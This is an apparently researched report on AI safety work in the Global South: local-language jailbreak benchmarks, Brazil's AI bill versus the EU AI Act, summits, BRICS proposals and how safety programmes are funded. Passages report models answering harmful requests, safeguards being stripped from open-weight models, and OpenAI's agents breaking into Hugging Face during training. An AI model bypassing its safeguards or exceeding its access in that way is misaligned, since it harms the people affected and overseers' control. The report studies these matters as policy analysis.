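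For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the threshold is only about $40 million. A failed harvest or one large fraud could cost that much. Such a loss would be terrible for the country, but it is very different from the catastrophes that most people in AI safety have in mind. A company that had to test for losses of this size in every small economy might never finish.

#### What they concede

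Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't find any form of misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, that is unique to Africa. Developers everywhere use the same mathematics and similar model designs, so a model that learns to cheat on its objective can do so anywhere. African conditions might expose such a fault sooner, because they differ more from the model's training data.

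They also admit that their method could miss an entirely new danger, because it starts from known ones and checks whether AI could magnify them. No set of tests can cover every combination of conditions. Local tests also take time, especially where health or infrastructure data doesn't exist yet, and the results may come after a government has bought the system.

Ireri and colleagues address the objection that it may be unfair to hold AI to a higher standard than African doctors, who also learn from textbooks based largely on Western research. They reply that doctors adjust as they see local patients, while a model may not adjust unless someone trains and tests it for those conditions.

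The requirement that AI be essential to the harm may be the hardest to apply. Ireri and colleagues based their threshold on massacres in Ethiopia and Nigeria and political violence in Côte d'Ivoire and Burundi, all of which happened without frontier AI. A tester would have to show that a model could turn a smaller conflict into one of that size. They suggest ways to estimate this, such as combining AI experts' forecasts of what models will be able to do with local specialists' judgement of what would follow, but they haven't yet run such a test.

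### A network to share the work

Several organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the founders, lists the others as Digital Futures Lab, ITS-Rio, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab in India, said many Southern countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon and that civil society groups could do some of the testing.

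The network announced five projects for its first year. It planned to build benchmarks in several languages, classify AI harms related to gender, help governments set conditions when they buy AI, improve evaluation methods, and check whether AI health tools work for doctors. None is specifically about loss of control or weapons.

The network's known output so far is modest. By June, it had sent proposals to a United Nations dialogue on AI and announced a Global South AI Safety Report, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report is due before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. The network doesn't seem to have released a finished benchmark yet, which isn't surprising after less than a year.

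Bhat, Hamna and colleagues were already doing similar work in *Samiksha*, which evaluated language models in 11 Indian languages with help from the communities that speak them. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers people paid digital work, shares the project with Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project. Karya reports collecting more than 20,000 questions of the kind people actually ask. Starting from such questions is a good way to find phrases like "thrown away water".

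Local testing is expensive to repeat across thousands of languages. At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep it going at that scale. Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre worried that the several safety networks starting at once might compete. He suggested that they concentrate on problems no country can solve alone.

### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

Most of these tests concern everyday harms, and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, would probably not object to that focus. In a discussion reported in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI but said the real existential threats to Africa are the immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. Hate speech about disabled people is worth preventing even if it has no connection to catastrophic risk.

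For someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk, whether to spend time on such tests depends on what they hope to learn.

There is little evidence that asking for dangerous help in a language the model handles poorly adds much to the risk. Many of the requests in these benchmarks concern fraud, harassment or hate speech, and the judges check whether a model did what the user asked, not whether the answer would work. A model that struggles with Igbo may give useless instructions in Igbo. An attacker can also try many times, so a model that answers 11 percent of harmful requests in English is already a problem, and a slightly higher rate in another language makes little difference. A determined attacker could also retrain an open-weight model instead.

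A better test would have specialists grade a model's answers to dangerous technical questions in several languages, without knowing which language each answer came from. *ROK-FORTRESS* comes closest to this because it compares English with Korean on national security and public safety. Korean answers were on average half as long as English ones, so graders must also avoid mistaking length for danger. The results may not apply to Igbo, which has far less training data than Korean.

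The idea that local conditions create new routes to disaster is more plausible, though nobody has demonstrated it. Suppose an AI tool in 1,000 clinics caused 3,000 deaths in six months, enough to meet Ireri and colleagues' threshold. Each clinic would see an average of one extra death every two months, and its staff might never suspect the tool. A test in a well-equipped London hospital wouldn't reveal the problem either. But the tool might also save lives in clinics that have no doctor, and testers would have to subtract those lives from the deaths before calling the result a disaster. A trial that introduced the tool in some clinics before others and compared deaths would provide better evidence than any benchmark.

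Okolo, who co-wrote the paper on African evaluations, said in the same discussion as Thigo that databases of AI accidents barely cover Africa. When she searched one for "Africa", it returned entries about African Americans. If nobody records small failures, testers will find it hard to guess which large ones are possible.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that these methods improve testing everywhere. MiJaBench found a bigger gap between groups in English than in Portuguese. Requests with African settings exposed failures in English that the original JailbreakBench requests had missed. Separating confusion from refusal would help any tester, including one checking for dangerous abilities, because a model that doesn't understand a question about viruses may understand it after an update.

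MiJaBench may also be relevant to catastrophic risk. If models learn to refuse particular examples without learning what makes them harmful, a model that refuses one dangerous request could help with another that its developer never thought of. This is only an inference from hate speech, and dangerous biology may differ because developers put much more effort into blocking it. A team with access to a current model could check by training it to refuse some kinds of dangerous request and testing it on others.

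Northern testers can already use some of this work. *LSR* runs on Inspect, free software from the British AI Security Institute, so the institute could easily add LSR's West African requests to its existing tests. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes plans to collect text-and-image prompts about local hazards, written by people in at least six regions of East and South Asia. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) offers a plan for such research that students in the South can follow on a small budget. So far, there is no good evidence that developers have changed a frontier model because of a Southern benchmark.

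Publishing a benchmark helps other researchers, but it also lets developers train their models to pass it. According to slides from NeurIPS, testers should build a separate benchmark for each language and culture, and shouldn't release one that will inform important decisions. MiJaBench and TukaBench are public. A group in Nairobi could publish half of its requests so that others can check the method, and test new models with the rest, which frontier developers couldn't easily write themselves.

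## How much influence do Southern researchers have over AI rules?

When Brazilian researchers expose a fault in a model, the company that built it can fix the fault or ignore it. A law or an international agreement could require the company to fix it. Researchers can try to influence their own parliament, which in Latin America usually means improving on a European text. Their influence on international agreements depends on how much say their governments have.

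### The European model in Latin America

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and sets few for most others. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT.

Many countries had already modelled their privacy laws on the EU's, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes the AI Act having a similar influence, known as the Brussels Effect. Borrowing from EU law gives legislators with small staffs ready-made definitions that foreign companies already understand. Critics worry that the rules won't fit countries with different social norms and weaker enforcement.

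The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work found that Peru's AI law and the main AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia all cite the European Act. Peru's Law 31814, together with a regulation issued in 2025, became the region's first binding set of general AI rules to take effect.

At the time of the 2026 mapping, Chile, Mexico and Colombia had bills but no general AI law. Chile has at least two bills, one of which would cover any AI system operating in the country, even if a company runs it from abroad. A Mexican bill from April 2024 would require companies to get official approval before deploying a system, and another, led by the governing party, Morena, would classify risks using a traffic-light system. Colombia's government proposed a risk-based bill in 2025.

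Brazil's bill, PL 2338, is the most developed of these, but it has moved slowly. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, the following March, according to the Senado Federal's official record. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and campaign group, counted 12 public hearings held by a Chamber committee between May and September 2025.

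In June 2026 the president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies ruled out an immediate vote on the AI bill because the deputy in charge of it was still writing his report (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026)). A month later, Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The law firm Barbieri Advogados had predicted in *Brazil’s AI Act* that a bill not passed by August would most likely slip to 2027. If the Chamber makes significant changes to the bill, the Senate will have to vote again.

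### What Brazil kept and what it left out

The map's strongest criticism of these laws and bills is that none has a compute threshold, a loss-of-control provision or a tier for the most capable models. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The criticism is mostly right about Brazil's bill, although it uses the European term "systemic risk".

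The table compares the European Act with PL 2338. The Brazilian entries on general-purpose models come from a 2024 draft that Brazil's Senate published and later amended. The ban on autonomous weapons was in the text that a Senate committee approved in December 2024.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's PL 2338 |
|---|---|---|
| What "systemic risk" means | Large-scale harm from the most capable models to health, safety, security, rights or society | Significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights |
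| How a model enters the category | Automatically presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the European Commission can add others | The developer's own preliminary assessment |
| Tests | Developers must test the model, including by attacking it | Developers must document the tests they carry out |
| Dangers found | Developers must assess and reduce them | Developers must document those they can't reduce |
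| Theft of the model | Developers must protect against it | No specific duty in the section on general-purpose models |
| Energy and waste | Developers must document energy use | Developers must design the system to use less |
| Autonomous weapons | Military uses are outside the Act | Banned |

A Brazilian court could well decide that a model that helped someone start an epidemic posed a systemic risk, because it would threaten the right to life. But under the draft, the developer makes the first assessment and considers the uses it can reasonably expect. Few companies expect their customers to make biological weapons, so a developer may leave that risk out. A threshold based on computing power doesn't depend on what the developer expects.

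The Senate committee also weakened the bill. The draft had required every developer of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and reliable information before releasing a system commercially. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) report in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that the committee deleted this duty. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, which helped draft the original bill, and they welcomed the final text despite the deletion.

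Even the EU AI Act contains little about loss of control. Its binding articles don't use the phrase, though the preamble mentions problems of control and alignment with human intentions. The details are in a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which lists loss of control among four risks that companies should assess.

Codes of good practice could give Brazilian safety researchers another way to get loss of control into the rules. Under the Senate draft, developers of general-purpose models could show that they comply by following these codes, which a public authority would approve. If these provisions survive in the final law, researchers could get the subject into a code without persuading Congress to reopen the bill. But the draft also lets the authority simplify or waive the duties on general-purpose models, so companies could use this stage to weaken them.

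African governments have copied Europe less closely. The African Union's 2024 strategy has its own risk categories, including environmental damage and threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* connects the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The strategy is closer to *antropofagia* than most Latin American bills are, but none of its main categories is about catastrophe.

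### Whom would a frontier rule bind?

Suppose Brazil's Chamber added the European threshold word for word. No Latin American developer would be likely to cross it. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the basis of LatamGPT, on about 15 trillion tokens:

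6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about two-thirds of the threshold, and LatamGPT's extra training was much too cheap to make up the difference.

The rule would bind foreign companies that sell in Brazil. The Senate draft covers general-purpose models however a company supplies them, including through an online service or under a free licence. A company that already prepares safety documents for Brussels could send the same documents to Brasília for little more than the cost of translation. This would do little to make the world safer, because the company would have run the tests anyway. But Brazilian officials, who struggled to get any access to Mythos, would learn the results.

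The draft's frontier rule could also bind some Brazilians, because the draft treats anyone who substantially modifies a system as its developer. A company in São Paulo that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and sold the result would be legally responsible for it. Brazil can punish that company much more easily than it can punish Moonshot. Holding such companies responsible may be the most useful thing a frontier rule could do in a country without a frontier laboratory.

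Brazil's bill would leave several dangers unaddressed. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as the European Act does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a training run, so neither law's rules on released models would have done much to prevent it. A Brazilian law also couldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model privately in California. Brazil would need an agreement with the United States to do that.

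### Attending, drafting and deciding

In 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts checked which countries belonged to seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, about 61 percent of the UN's members, belonged to none. Most of those 118 were in the South.

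The count treats all kinds of membership alike, although a government can sign a declaration it had no part in writing, or help write a treaty and then not join it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, and according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* none of them was from the South. The chapter argues that Southern countries should help originate such agreements instead of signing them after others have drafted them.

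The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. For its first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries each nominated an adviser. They included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and China, a better balance between North and South than in most of the field. The advisers commented on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, and a separate group of writers decided what to publish.

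Most of the writers worked at Northern institutions. One was Okolo, who co-wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* and was then at Brookings in Washington. Researchers who join Northern institutions may therefore get closer to writing such a document than those whose governments nominate them from home.

The UN's new scientific panel on AI spreads its seats more widely among countries. Its 40 members must come from at least 20 countries, because no more than two can have the same nationality. One of its two chairs must be from a developing country. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, over the objections of the United States. The panel assesses evidence and can't order companies to do anything.

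China's forums are also unbalanced. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a global system centred on the UN in which all countries are fairly represented. Its contributors include a researcher from a federal university in southern Brazil and two people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Most of the others work for Chinese companies, universities and institutes, and none of the organisations listed is from sub-Saharan Africa.

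#### What India did as host

Southern countries come closest to deciding AI rules when they host summits, because the host has the most control over the agenda. Rwanda hosted an African AI summit in April 2025, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the summit's declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. In February 2026, India became the first Southern country to host a summit in the global series that Britain began in 2023.

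India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave much more attention to development and access than Britain had at its own. Leading AI companies there voluntarily committed to improving testing in more languages and cultural settings, and to sharing anonymised data on how people use AI. The first commitment seems to match the aims of MiJaBench and TukaBench. It suggests that a Southern host can get companies to at least promise to address a Southern concern.

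The summit did less to address catastrophic risk. Its declaration was voluntary, and a government that sets the agenda won't necessarily include loss of control. People who think extreme risk distracts from present harms would consider that an improvement, but those who want a binding agreement on frontier models lost a chance to pursue it at one of the few regular meetings of the governments concerned.

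### South Africa's proposal to BRICS

Seven months later, also in New Delhi, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, made the clearest Southern proposal on catastrophic risk. At the BRICS summit on 13 September 2026, he proposed that the group set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and has since expanded.

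Ramaphosa wanted four things to support global oversight of AI: principles for human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as models become more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he warned about AI helping with biological weapons, about advanced cyberattacks, and about systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control".

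Ramaphosa's position is very different from that of the Nigerian officials who told Oladimeji that existential risk was somebody else's problem. He attributed the warnings to the people building the most powerful systems, and agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies need outside audits and government oversight. Politicians who distrust campaigners may find it harder to dismiss a warning from the industry itself.

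The Latin American bills lack safeguards that become stricter as AI systems become more capable. South Africa has proposed such safeguards internationally, and they are close to the part of the European model that Brazil left out.

A year earlier, BRICS foreign ministers had asked for AI governance under the UN, with a meaningful role for developing countries (SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025)). Ramaphosa's proposal is more specific, and BRICS has an advantage over most Southern groups because China is a member. A BRICS mechanism that could test Chinese models before release would cover some of the strongest models outside the United States. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the proposal and all four supporting measures, but not the warnings about weapons and loss of control (*South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026)).

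It is unclear whether China would let Brazilian or South African scientists examine an unreleased model. At the same summit, Ramaphosa also backed a Chinese plan for AI in BRICS, according to the headline of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. If China led the work and paid for most of it, the other members would have to show that the evaluations were independent. American companies would be unlikely to submit their models in any case, so the mechanism would be most useful if it shared methods with the existing network of safety institutes, which does not include China.

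### What Southern countries can bargain with

People who expect the South to influence frontier AI usually point to its votes, markets, minerals, data centres or ability to mediate. Each of these could bring a country some benefit, but an agreement to prevent a catastrophe needs commitments from the United States and China in particular.

Votes count most at the UN, where the 118 countries missing from the other initiatives have an equal vote. The appointment of the scientific panel showed that these countries can win against American opposition. A respected panel could make it harder for governments to deny a danger. But General Assembly resolutions don't bind American or Chinese companies, and even a large majority can't carry out a pause without the countries that have the laboratories.

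India and Brazil have some influence over what companies sell in their markets, but a company would probably not slow down its research to keep those customers. Several countries could gain more influence by adopting the same rule, such as one requiring companies to report serious incidents to all of them at once. Latin American governments already work from the same European template, which would make this easier.

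Data centres and their power supply depend on minerals such as copper and lithium. Ramaphosa told BRICS that countries should process their minerals where they mine them, which would bring more of the income to Africa but wouldn't make AI safer. A government could in theory refuse to export copper until companies accepted inspections, but it would lose revenue immediately while buyers turned to other exporters. Chile is a major copper exporter and still couldn't get access to Mythos.

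Data centres seem to be the South's weakest source of influence over AI rules. Africa has about 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity, and most of that runs models instead of training them, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) by SAIIA, a South African think tank. SAIIA argues that African and BRICS countries can gain real control only by pooling resources.

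A country might matter to an agreement on limiting the training of dangerous models, though, because of the data centres it could host in future. If the United States and China agreed on limits, a company could try to move its training to a country outside the agreement. The two countries would then need other governments to count chips and admit inspectors. A country with cheap electricity and room to build could ask for something in return, such as a place on the inspection body. This leverage is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the other kinds, but it depends on the United States and China agreeing first.

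The Brazilian researcher hopes Brazil can mediate between the United States and China, since it belongs to BRICS with China and has long-standing ties to the United States. But mediators are useful when two sides can't talk directly, and the United States and China set up their channel on AI safety without one. Brazil or India might have more to offer if that channel broke down, or if an agreement between two countries had to be extended to many.

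Latin America has a precedent for influencing a technology it doesn't possess. In 1967 its governments agreed on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Mexico led the negotiations. All five of the original nuclear powers later signed a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The treaty didn't remove any warheads from the American or Soviet arsenals, and a regional ban would not keep out an AI system that had escaped human control. But the treaty shows that countries without a dangerous technology can write a text that the countries with it will sign, especially if signing requires little of them.

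### Where one researcher comes in

Individuals have had the most direct influence in Brazil. In 2022 the Senate thought an earlier AI bill was too weak and moving too fast, so it asked a committee of legal experts to write a replacement, as The Brazilian Report describes. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a senior judge, led the committee with law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, and its text became PL 2338. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil also contributed to the text.

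Many of the people involved were specialists in privacy and fundamental rights, which probably helps explain why the bill defines systemic risk in those terms. A committee that included someone who tests frontier models might have defined it differently.

Their influence shrank once the bill reached politicians. Zanatta and Rielli describe how the main industry confederation got the Senate to remove protections against mass layoffs, while famous musicians and actors campaigned successfully for payment when AI companies use their work. Safety researchers in Brazil have no comparable backing, so they may have more success with technical points that nobody powerful opposes.

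The deputies' vote has been delayed, so researchers can still propose changes to the bill's definition of "systemic risk". In July 2025 a professor sent the Chamber committee *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a set of proposals that began with the bill's definitions and suggested adding three concepts. A safety researcher could likewise propose a sentence that adds public safety and loss of control to the definition of "systemic risk".

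If the bill passes, researchers will have more opportunities to influence AI rules. It would create a committee of AI scientists and specialists to guide AI development, and the data protection authority would represent Brazil in international AI bodies. A researcher who advises that authority on a domestic code could later join its delegation or be Brazil's nominee for the next safety report.

Governments elsewhere may need such help even more. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy weeks after the cabinet had approved it, because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. SAIIA reports that the department had used generative AI to draft the policy and hadn't checked the results. A graduate student could have found the false references in a day or two. The draft would have created a national AI commission and an insurance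 fund for people harmed by AI.

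## What does each route cost, and who pays?

In AI safety, a donor abroad usually pays the people who do the work, such as a graduate student who checks a ministry's references. The table shows the cost per person in six cases. The MATS figures assume that a fellow spends the whole computing budget.

| Programme | Cost per person | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 12 weeks | About $60,000 (technical) or $40,000 (other tracks) | Stipend and computing | Housing, meals, travel, staff, mentors' time |
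| Cape Town cooperative AI fellowship, three months | About $20,500 | Stipend, housing, travel, research managers, overheads | Mentors' time |
| ILINA junior fellowship | $12,000 | Stipend | Travel, staff, teaching, mentors' time |
| AISAR scholarship, six months part-time | About $12,800 | A $77,000 grant divided among six scholars | Professors' time |
| Bogotá hackathon, one weekend | $104 | Food, venue, travel, software | The organiser's time, prizes, judging |
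| Organiser in Buenos Aires, six months full-time | $18,000 | Salary of $3,000 a month | Events and courses |

MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, and technical fellows can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Fellows who win an extension get $7,680 a month, so a full extra year costs about $92,000 in stipend alone.

The Cape Town organisers published their budget on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to fund. Per fellow, about $9,400 (46 percent) goes to stipends and about $410 (2 percent) to computing, enough for roughly 100 hours of an AI research agent at $4 an hour. Some research on cooperation needs little computing, but a fellow who wanted to train models would soon spend the $410.

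The cheapest programmes rely on unpaid work. Paying the Bogotá organiser half the Buenos Aires rate for six weeks of preparation would have raised the cost per participant from $104 to about $170. An American donor funds AISAR, but Argentina contributes too, because the professors who mentor AISAR's students work for a public university.

Adapting Northern tests has no obvious price per person. The nearest figure is a $134,000 grant from the British AI Security Institute to AI Safety South Africa for research on how to evaluate models.

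### What the prices don't measure

A donor could send almost 600 people to a hackathon like Bogotá's for the price of one technical place at MATS. If a MATS place has a one-in-four chance of producing a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, hackathons would need to produce one such researcher per about 2,300 participants to do equally well for the same money.

Hackathons cost little per participant, but a participant who wants to become a researcher still needs months of training. If one in 100 gets that far, finding that person costs about $10,400, and training them at MATS costs another $60,000. A donor who funded only hackathons would produce many keen beginners and leave someone else to pay for the training, which costs more.

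Even a funder who knows the cost of an extra researcher can't use it to work out the cost of reducing risk. One researcher may persuade a company to fix a dangerous model while another spends years repeating known results, and the funder can't predict from a budget what a researcher will achieve.

The closest figure to a cost per result comes from Carreras con Impacto, a mentoring programme for Spanish speakers. *Sentinel biosecurity program in Guatemala* (Sevilla, 2022) reports that its first two rounds cost $90,000. About eight people changed careers or won grants because of the programme, at a cost of roughly $11,000 each. Sevilla declares a personal connection to the programme. Winning a grant is also much easier than lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

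### One donor under several names

Most of this money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple whose fortune comes from Facebook. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* estimates that the funder has given roughly $800,000 to build up safety work in the region.

The published grants total about $1.62 million, roughly twice the map's total for the whole region. Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp $301,197 in June 2023, and a second grant added $652,465, so this one programme received more than the map's regional total. Open Philanthropy also gave $390,155 for the AI risk programme at ITAM in Mexico City. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses* records another $189,000. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the $77,000 for AISAR, and the remaining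 $12,500 was for the Buenos Aires hub.

The total depends on what counts as regional safety work. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* describes a $110,000 grant to a group based in Spain for work in both the European Union and Latin America. Including it would bring the total to about $1.73 million. The same group received another $212,510 for a website on AI risks that isn't specific to Latin America. Excluding Condor Camp, which covered existential risk in general, would lower the total to about $670,000, so the map may be based on a narrower definition.

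More than 80 percent of the $1.62 million went to Condor Camp and the Mexican fellowship, which have both closed, so the region's surviving groups have received very little. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a single grant of about $2.3 million to ERA in Cambridge for two programmes and a conference. BlueDot in London received $25.6 million over three years.

Some of this money reaches the South through other organisations, which makes a group's funding look more varied than it is. Besides the $12,500 from Coefficient, BAISH lists $15,000 from BlueDot and $6,000 from Kairos, which supports university safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records that Kairos received $886,285 from Open Philanthropy in 2024. If Coefficient lost interest in the subject, all three funders would probably have less to give. BAISH also lists $27,000 from a newer funder,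 grantmaking.ai.

The Cape Town group is less exposed. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety South Africa $117,000 for general support, less than the British institute's grant. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, gave $30,000 for the fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged another $100,000. The organisers had enough for six fellows when they appealed for more money to reach 12 to 15, and they ended up with ten.

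### Who else could pay?

The whole field depends heavily on Coefficient. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That was nearly three-quarters of the total from the funders it lists, though some money appears twice because these funders also give to one another.

That share could fall to a little over half in 2026, even though the bulletin forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its large stake in OpenAI, so a Southern group that wants to test OpenAI's models might not feel more independent with that foundation as its second donor.

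The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants worth $35 million in 2025. Neither BAISH nor the Cape Town fellowship lists it as a funder. Its applications close between April and July, and its recommendations follow between September and November.

Manifund suits small Southern groups better. It gave about $6 million in 2025, with an average grant of around $26,000, close to what BAISH wants for its first posts. Coefficient's average published grant was about $1.8 million. Some of Manifund's money goes through "regrantors", individuals who each receive a budget and decide what to fund. Manifund counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants. An organiser in Nairobi has to convince only one regrantor, and the money can arrive within days. But someone unknown to all the regrantors may find it as hard to get noticed as a fellowship applicant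 without references.

### Aid agencies and science councils

Canadian and British aid programmes fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The UCT AI Initiative names the funders as Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign office. The hub is part of AI4D, a wider programme that the two funders launched in 2023 with £38 million.

There seems to be no public figure for the hub, but another laboratory's funding gives an idea of the scale. IDRC lists C$1,977,900 over four years, or very roughly US$1.4 million, for its *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*. If the hub received a similar amount, one African university centre would have nearly as much as Open Philanthropy has given to all of Latin America. IDRC lists another C$8,373,900 over three years for its *Africa Compute Initiative*, which is meant to give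 African researchers access to computing power. Safety researchers could benefit from it, though it isn't specifically for them.

Four years of funding is long for this field. A university can admit a doctoral student knowing that the money will probably cover most of the degree, which a six-month grant doesn't allow. But a new government in London or Ottawa can cut aid budgets for reasons unrelated to AI.

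National science councils would be a steadier, local source of money. But the Latin America map found no specific funding for AI safety at Brazil's CNPq, the São Paulo state foundation FAPESP, Argentina's CONICET, Chile's ANID or Mexico's Conahcyt, though all five fund AI research more broadly. The map was one researcher's search, and a council may have funded a safety project under another heading. India's government does fund its 13 safety projects, but through its AI programme.

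A professor in Buenos Aires or Santiago could still apply to a general AI programme with a proposal on, for example, detecting deception in language models. The reviewers would probably judge it as ordinary computer science. Applying this way may be easier than persuading a council to create a new category, and a grant would give the next applicant a precedent.

### What stopped when FTX failed

The clearest case of a lost project is Sentinel, a system to detect new diseases early. Its organisers planned to bring rapid tests and genetic sequencing to Guatemala, train local professionals and connect them through shared software. They were counting on the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to pay for the first 18 months. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, they had to look for another donor. Sentinel wasn't an AI project, but it is relevant to AI safety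 because detecting an epidemic quickly would make a country safer if AI ever helped someone start one.

Other groups in the region were short of money too. Carreras con Impacto needed $200,000 for 2023, and EA México was waiting for decisions on its grant applications. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which advises Spanish-speaking governments on extreme risks, had enough money for three months and wanted $733,000 for the year. During 2023 it raised $95,000, enough for six more months. Sevilla, one of its founders, directly attributes only Sentinel's shortage to FTX, and the others might have struggled anyway.

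The Latin America map goes further, saying the collapse cancelled outreach across the region's effective altruism community, but it doesn't list the cancelled projects. Its broader warning is reasonable, since a field with one or two donors can shrink suddenly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

After the collapse, Open Philanthropy's two Condor grants kept the camps going for a while but left the programme more dependent on a single donor. If Coefficient changed its priorities, AISAR could lose its main source of money and BAISH would probably lose several at once.

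### Can foreign money pay for local questions?

Dependence on foreign donors also affects how people at home see the field. The Latin America map argues that local institutions are wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda" when American philanthropy pays for nearly every safety programme. It doesn't survey deans or ministers, but the professors' warnings to newcomers about a doomsday cult suggest that this wariness is real. Distrust can also prolong the dependence, because a university that distrusts a programme won't give it a permanent post, so the programme has to go back to the same foreign donor.

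The ILINA Program uses foreign money to fund research on questions that Africans set. It raised money for its fellows' stipends through Manifund, while its own staff decide what the fellows can study. In a recent list of topics, ILINA put African AI policymaking first and welcomed projects that collect new data on the effects of AI in African countries.

But the same list includes a call for policies "aligned with AI safety objectives". The donor didn't need to choose the questions, because ILINA already shared the donor's main aim. A harder test would be whether the donor would pay a fellow to study police cameras in Nairobi.

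In the Cape Town fellowship, by contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged most of the early money and set the research direction. Fellows could work on another topic under a "wildcard track", but only if another funder paid for the work.

Donors with different aims can give researchers more choice. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the African Hub's task as getting African priorities into global safety debates. The hub focuses on present harms. Coefficient itself has more than one aim. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call for research, policy and field-building on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call is worth $10 million to $30 million, and even the lower figure is about six times the Latin American total.

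A Kenyan researcher can therefore get foreign money to work on either present harms or catastrophic risk, but foreign funders still decide how much goes to each. Local funding would change that more than another foreign donor would. If the University of Buenos Aires paid half of a safety lecturer's salary, for instance, it would have a say in the work and a reason to keep the post when a grant ended.

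### Grants that can't pay salaries

BAISH's donors have barred salaries. A donor may have good reasons to do this, since a small grant for student events can't support a career and volunteers cost little. But volunteers leave when they graduate or find paid work, and they take their contacts and experience with them.

BAISH has made two requests for staff money. The smaller, for $27,000, would pay a community lead and a part-time operations lead for six months. The grant from grantmaking.ai is for exactly that amount, so it may be meant for these posts. With the larger, for $45,000, BAISH would also hire someone to lead its governance work, including advising local politicians. Six months is a short time to win a politician's trust, and the new staff would have to start looking for their next grant almost immediately.

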